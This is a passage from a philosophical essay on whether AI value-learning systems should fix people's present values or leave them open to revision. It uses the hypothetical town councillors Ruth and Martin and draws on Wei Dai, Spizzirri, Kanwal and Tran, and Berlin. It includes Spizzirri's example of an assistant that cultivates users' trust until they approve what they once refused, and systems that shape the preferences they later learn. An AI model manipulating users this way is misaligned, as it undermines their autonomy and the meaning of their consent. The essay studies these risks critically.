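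The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has written about AI and metaethics, worries about building such a system on the assumption that moral anti-realism is true. If anti-realism is false, the system might find something like racism among people's basic values and preserve it, even though it was a mistake all along. He has said he would accept moral realism if philosophically minded people reached a consensus on it after spending hundreds of years in a safe environment trying out every argument, or if an AI that people had good reason to trust at philosophy gave a convincing argument for it.

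Armstrong answered that his method could easily include this as a conditional meta-preference, which would apply only if one of these things happened. He would give it a large role but not a dominating one. He is sure that Wei Dai feels strongly about the matter, but not strongly enough to outweigh everything else Wei Dai wants at other times. Anyone who wanted moral realism to dominate if it proved true would have to write that into the procedure. Armstrong also finds it hard to see how moral realism could be true without convincing everyone.

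In effect, Armstrong holds that a wish to change one's values can outweigh present values rather than override them. But it is odd to weigh a wish for correction this way. Even if an author cares much less about spelling than about other things, the proofreader he hires shouldn't weigh his wish for correct spelling against his fondness for his own way of spelling "accommodate". She should ask whether the correction falls within what he hired her to do. Similarly, a system that treats Ruth's wish as one preference among many could describe her accurately and still get the purpose of her wish wrong.

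Perhaps a system could leave open only the values on which people tend to improve. Armstrong has suggested that some moral changes have a direction. Almost anyone who knew the facts would recognize that the abolition of slavery benefited people. Other changes, such as the decline of honor and the extended family, look to him more like drift, and he suspects that people in the past would have thought them a loss. Ruth's loyalty to her neighbors seems to belong with honor and family, so a designer might see nothing in it for her to improve.

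Wei Dai replied that an anti-realist can't make that distinction so easily. Slave owners gave their own welfare more weight than that of the people they enslaved, and some Southerners who owned no slaves valued a way of life that depended on slavery. If anti-realism is true, these look like basic values too, and by the old standards their end was as much a loss as the decline of the family. Armstrong could answer that people can value family ties for everyone, including strangers, whereas nobody values slavery in that way. This difference is real, but it matters only if someone thinks it does. Ruth might value loyalty in every town and still vote to leave the next valley without heating.

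### Meta-preferences as contested values

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects to using meta-preferences to settle conflicts among values. When liberty and equality conflict, some people would put liberty first and others would seek a compromise. Choosing between these meta-preferences requires a value judgment, which people also disagree about. Spizzirri concludes that we must either stop at an arbitrary choice or keep appealing to higher-level preferences without ever reaching a specification. This resembles the regress objection to Frankfurt, but it concerns what people should do rather than which attitudes are their own.

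The objection works well against a designer who hopes an AI can use meta-preferences to resolve every conflict. Ruth, however, asks the system only to leave her able to reconsider, not to put the valley before her town or rank loyalty below fairness. That is still a value, and Martin rejects it, so someone has to choose between them. But people can agree to leave a matter open without agreeing on how to resolve it, as a jury does when it asks to hear a witness again.

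Spizzirri's conclusion is close to that of the numbered argument, although he doesn't rely on anyone's wish to improve. He thinks a specification of values becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to the process it governs. One of his reasons is that powerful systems change what moral words mean. In one example, designers train an AI assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval, before it does anything important. The assistant later becomes part of its users' lives and wins their trust, partly because trusting users are easier to help. They now approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval, but it has cultivated that approval, and the designers had never needed to distinguish cultivated approval from any other kind.

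Spizzirri thinks a system that relearned Ruth's values every January would not avoid closure, because it would still pursue a fixed target until the next update replaced it with a newer one. A system that serves her loyalty all year might also choose what she reads and whom she sees, and so help shape the values it learns the following January. It could then relearn her values accurately for thirty years and find no change.

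Still, no system can leave everything open, because it needs some rule for deciding whether Ruth has changed her mind or is merely tired. According to a comment on *A theory of human values*, designers must at some point hand control to a framework or reflection procedure that they have specified in advance. Spizzirri hopes for a system whose values keep developing through interaction, but he admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable. A designer who objects to fixing people's values therefore still has to defend the framework or procedure he fixes instead.

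### Letting the final self judge

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to state limits of this kind mathematically. They point out that AI systems already affect what people want, so a designer can't treat preferences as a fixed target. In their model, θ_t is a person's preference state at time t, from momentary urges to abstract values. A trajectory, τ, is the sequence of events in the world, the person's beliefs and preferences, and the system's actions, up to a final time T.

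The system tries to improve the person's well-being within several constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but they are limits that designers place on a system, and a particular user may not share them. One requires that the person endorse the trajectory when she looks back on it:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with the trajectory, judged by her final preferences, θ_T. It is high if she thinks some readily available change would have made the trajectory better. The system passes if J_refl stays within a tolerance the designers set.

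If this were the only constraint, a system that shaped Ruth's final preferences could easily satisfy it. Suppose the system keeps her loyal for ten years and runs the town as a loyal person would want. She looks back with the same values and finds little to regret. Beth, whose dean had her values replaced, would also be content with her ten years. If Ruth's values change, she may be ashamed of many of her old votes, which would make her more dissatisfied. A system can therefore do worse on this constraint because it let her grow. Ruth might still be dissatisfied if her values stayed the same and she kept wishing to be wiser, but the system could avoid this by letting the wish fade.

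Kanwal and Tran also include a constraint that limits the system's influence. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The distance between the two must stay below a limit at every step, and the total across steps must stay within a budget. This should rule out brainwashing like Beth's, which changed her priorities overnight.

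If we measure a system's influence by how far a person's values differ each year from their expected values without it, we may not catch a system that keeps the person the same. Suppose Ruth now gives a neighbor's loss 5 times as much weight as an outsider's, and call this number her partiality. Without the system, she is equally likely to move steadily to 3 or to 7 over the next ten years, so her expected partiality is 5 in every year. A system that freezes her partiality at 5 prevents either change, but it matches this average exactly, so its measured influence is zero. A system that helps her grow by moving steadily to 3 differs from the average by 0.2 in the first year, 0.4 in the second, and so on up to 2 in the tenth, for a total measured influence of 11.

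Designers could fix this by comparing the whole range of ways Ruth might develop, since freezing her would eliminate all but one. They could also choose another baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right one may be a human tutor. If a good tutor would have brought Ruth to 3, helping her get there would count as no influence, and freezing her would score 11. But to pick the tutor, the designers need a view about how Ruth ought to develop, and Kanwal and Tran accept that choices like this are normative.

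Two more of their constraints bear on permanence. One forbids the system to increase, on average, the factual errors that affect a person's preferences. A system that merely kept Ruth from learning how badly the flood hit the valley would satisfy it, because her error would not increase. Under the other, the system should preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want, and avoid locking in a path that makes their values less flexible. This constraint comes closest to protecting Ruth's wish, but it protects it less as the system grows more confident, and after studying her for thirty years the system might be very sure that she is loyal.

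Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter rule that Carroll and colleagues proposed. It permits only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences in question. Under this rule, a system couldn't make Ruth's loyalty permanent if a more impartial Ruth would object, and it couldn't lead her toward impartiality if a loyal Ruth would object. This appeals to anyone worried about manipulation. But doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so the system might do nothing even when Ruth asked for help. It could hardly recommend a book about the valley if some possible Ruth would rather not have read it.

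### What makes a change an improvement

Some researchers think the trouble starts with preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what human values mean, and that a utility function neglects the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that a record of choices looks the same whether someone puts her career first out of ambition or because of pressure from others. They think adding meta-preferences doesn't solve the problem, because we need ideas from outside the ranking to decide which preferences to trust. This seems right, since a ranking can show that Ruth wants to want something, but not whether she wants this because she doubts her values or because voters like wise councillors.

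Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which include people's reasons for their values and the connections among them. They mention an experiment by Klingefjord and colleagues, who used a language model to interview people about how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The researchers asked what people would pay attention to in choosing an answer, such as whether it was kind or supportive, and recorded those considerations as values. Asking which answer people preferred would have divided them, and asking for principles might have produced slogans.

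A system that recorded Ruth's loyalty in this way might learn that her loyalty is partly gratitude, and remind her that some of the people who helped her came from the next valley. It could not have learned this from her votes alone. It would also have some idea of what a better version of her loyalty might be.

Edelman and colleagues describe two ways one value can improve on another from the point of view of the person who holds it. The new value may correct an error or omission in the old one. Or it may be more comprehensive than two conflicting values and explain when each should take priority. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which requires honesty about a diagnosis and tact about a haircut. An anti-realist can use both tests, because neither requires moral facts independent of what people value.

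But these tests don't always show which direction of change is better. After living in the valley, Ruth might say her old loyalty left out the people who live there. If she had read her town's history first, she might say impartial people leave out what neighbors owe each other after four generations. Each version of Ruth would claim to have corrected an omission. Edelman and colleagues also think a more general principle of human dignity helps to show why the rejection of slavery was progress and not just a shift in preferences. But "Every town should look after its own people first" is also a general principle, and Ruth could adopt it without changing any of her votes. The tests are more useful for excluding bad changes. If Ruth's values changed because the system had flattered her for a year, she probably couldn't name any omission that the change had corrected.

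Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that people's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Anthropic wants Claude to treat the request differently if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities. The document counts supporting a person's growth as a sign of real care, and paternalism and moralizing as signs of disrespect.

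This gives a second-order desire some authority for others, at least if the person has expressed it. If a student has said that he wants to become a better programmer, Claude has a reason not to simply hand him the finished program, even though he asked for it tonight. A wish to write better code is easier to act on than a wish for better values, because the student and Claude can both tell whether the code works. Anthropic also wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to respect their right to reach their own conclusions, partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect a whole society. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to these intentions. The phrase "on reflection" also does not specify which reflection counts.

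### Acting in the name of a better self

The most serious warning about this kind of authority comes from the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin's "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), which predates all of these proposals. Berlin described how the ideal of governing oneself can turn into an excuse for tyranny. The first step is to divide a person into a higher self, which is rational and sees what is good, and a lower self full of passing desires. Someone else then claims to know what the higher self wants. He can ignore what the actual person says, or force her to do something else, and insist that he is only helping her to be free.

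Berlin allowed that coercing people for their own good might sometimes be justified, but he objected to claiming that it isn't coercion because their real selves have already agreed. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. Yudkowsky's system would be open to this charge if it overrode Ruth's vote and told her that her real vote was the one a wiser Ruth would cast.

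Ruth's wish doesn't answer Berlin, because it doesn't specify any change, even though it belongs to the actual Ruth and nobody has to invent a higher self who has it. If the system concludes that wisdom requires giving the flood fund to the valley, that conclusion comes from the system, and Ruth contributed only a general hope. A patient who tells her doctor that she wants to be healthier has not agreed to an operation. The system may tell Ruth what it thinks and, if she asks, help her arrange a month in the valley, but her wish doesn't license it to act against her present values without her agreement.

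A defender of the numbered argument can reply that he asks only for people's values to be kept revisable, which coerces them much less than changing those values would. If the system refrains from making Ruth's loyalty permanent, she can still vote for her neighbors tonight and for the rest of her life. Nobody has overruled a choice of hers in the name of a better one. This is a good reply, and it explains why a veto on permanence can have authority for others even when a mandate to change does not.

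The reply is harder to apply when someone asks for permanence. Suppose Martin asks the system to make him loyal forever. If the system refuses, it leaves him as he was, like a surgeon who declines to perform an irreversible operation. He can still ask his wife to write to him every week, and he may stay loyal until he dies. But if he finds another system that will do what he wants, and the first one prevents him from using it, the first system is coercing him. It couldn't defend this by citing a wish to grow, since he has none. It might have other reasons, for instance that Martin is acting in a panic after a quarrel, but it would have to give those reasons rather than speak for a wiser Martin.

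Refraining is also hard, because a system that recommends books to Ruth has to recommend some of them first, and we have seen that the order might affect what she comes to value. If it recommended nothing, others who wanted her attention would still influence her. We can't require the system to have no effect on her, but we can reasonably require it to tell her how it chooses, let her choose differently, and not hide what might change her mind. A librarian influences her readers too, but it would be much worse if she quietly removed every book that disagreed with them.

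Ruth and Martin also share a town. His wish to stay loyal covers only his own values, so it gives the system no reason to fix hers, and her wish gives it no reason to unsettle his. But the town can have only one set of rules for dividing its money, and they must be either permanent or open to amendment. Martin can stay loyal and argue for the rules he likes even if they are open, whereas permanent rules would let Ruth change her mind but not act on it. This is a good reason to keep them open, and it doesn't depend on whose desire is of a higher order. Martin does lose the assurance he wanted that the town would always put its own people first, but he had no right to secure it by binding everyone who will live there after him.

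The families in the next valley also have an interest in the rules. Their claim to a share of the flood fund is based on the houses they lost and would be just as strong if Ruth stopped wishing to be wiser, so her wish about herself can't settle what the system owes them.

### People who reflect badly

Keeping values open might not benefit people if reflection usually made them worse. In "Morality is Scary" (2021), Wei Dai worries that AI researchers assume other people, like themselves, suspect they are confused about morality and are eager to use reason to correct their mistakes. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, he considers the possibility that people acquire their moral beliefs largely by competing for status within a group, and that the winners are often those who hold the group's beliefs most fiercely.

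Suppose, for example, that the members of a town council compete to show who is most devoted to the town, and each uses an AI system to find better arguments for what he already believes. After ten years, they might all describe themselves as wiser. They would know more history and make fewer logical errors, but they would also have a contempt for the people of the next valley that none of them felt at the start.

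If Wei Dai is right, the second premise may be true of fewer people than the argument assumes, since many who say they want better values may instead want their group to admire the values they already have. Reflection would also be a less reliable way to judge values. If values passed the test whenever people endorsed them in the end, the council's would pass, because its members are thoroughly satisfied with what they have become.

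The worry supports fixing people's present values less than it might seem to, because those values came out of the same competition for status. If that competition has corrupted moral thinking, it did so before anyone built an AI, and making present values permanent would preserve the results. The best case for permanence is narrow. A person who is confident that torture is wrong might want to ensure that no future argument could change her mind, much as Sharon could accept a treatment that made her recovery permanent. This would protect her against reflecting badly, and she would lose little unless she was mistaken about torture. Fixing everything a society now believes about whom it may ignore would be much riskier.

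Improving the conditions in which people reflect may be more promising. Wei Dai's own test for moral realism depended on what people would conclude after centuries of discussion in a safe environment. A council might reflect better if its members voted by secret ballot, heard from the people their decisions affect, and had AI systems that raised objections as readily as they offered support. These conditions wouldn't guarantee a good result. Someone also has to choose them, and an AI company that imposed them on everyone for the sake of their wiser selves would invite Berlin's objection.

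Ruth could avoid that objection in her own case by choosing the safeguards herself. She might ask the system to show her the best case against each vote before she casts it, and to warn her if she has spent a month hearing only from people who agree with her. The system would then be acting on a request that the actual Ruth had made and could withdraw. If Martin declined these safeguards, the system could still tell him he was making a mistake, but it could not cite any wish of his to justify insisting.
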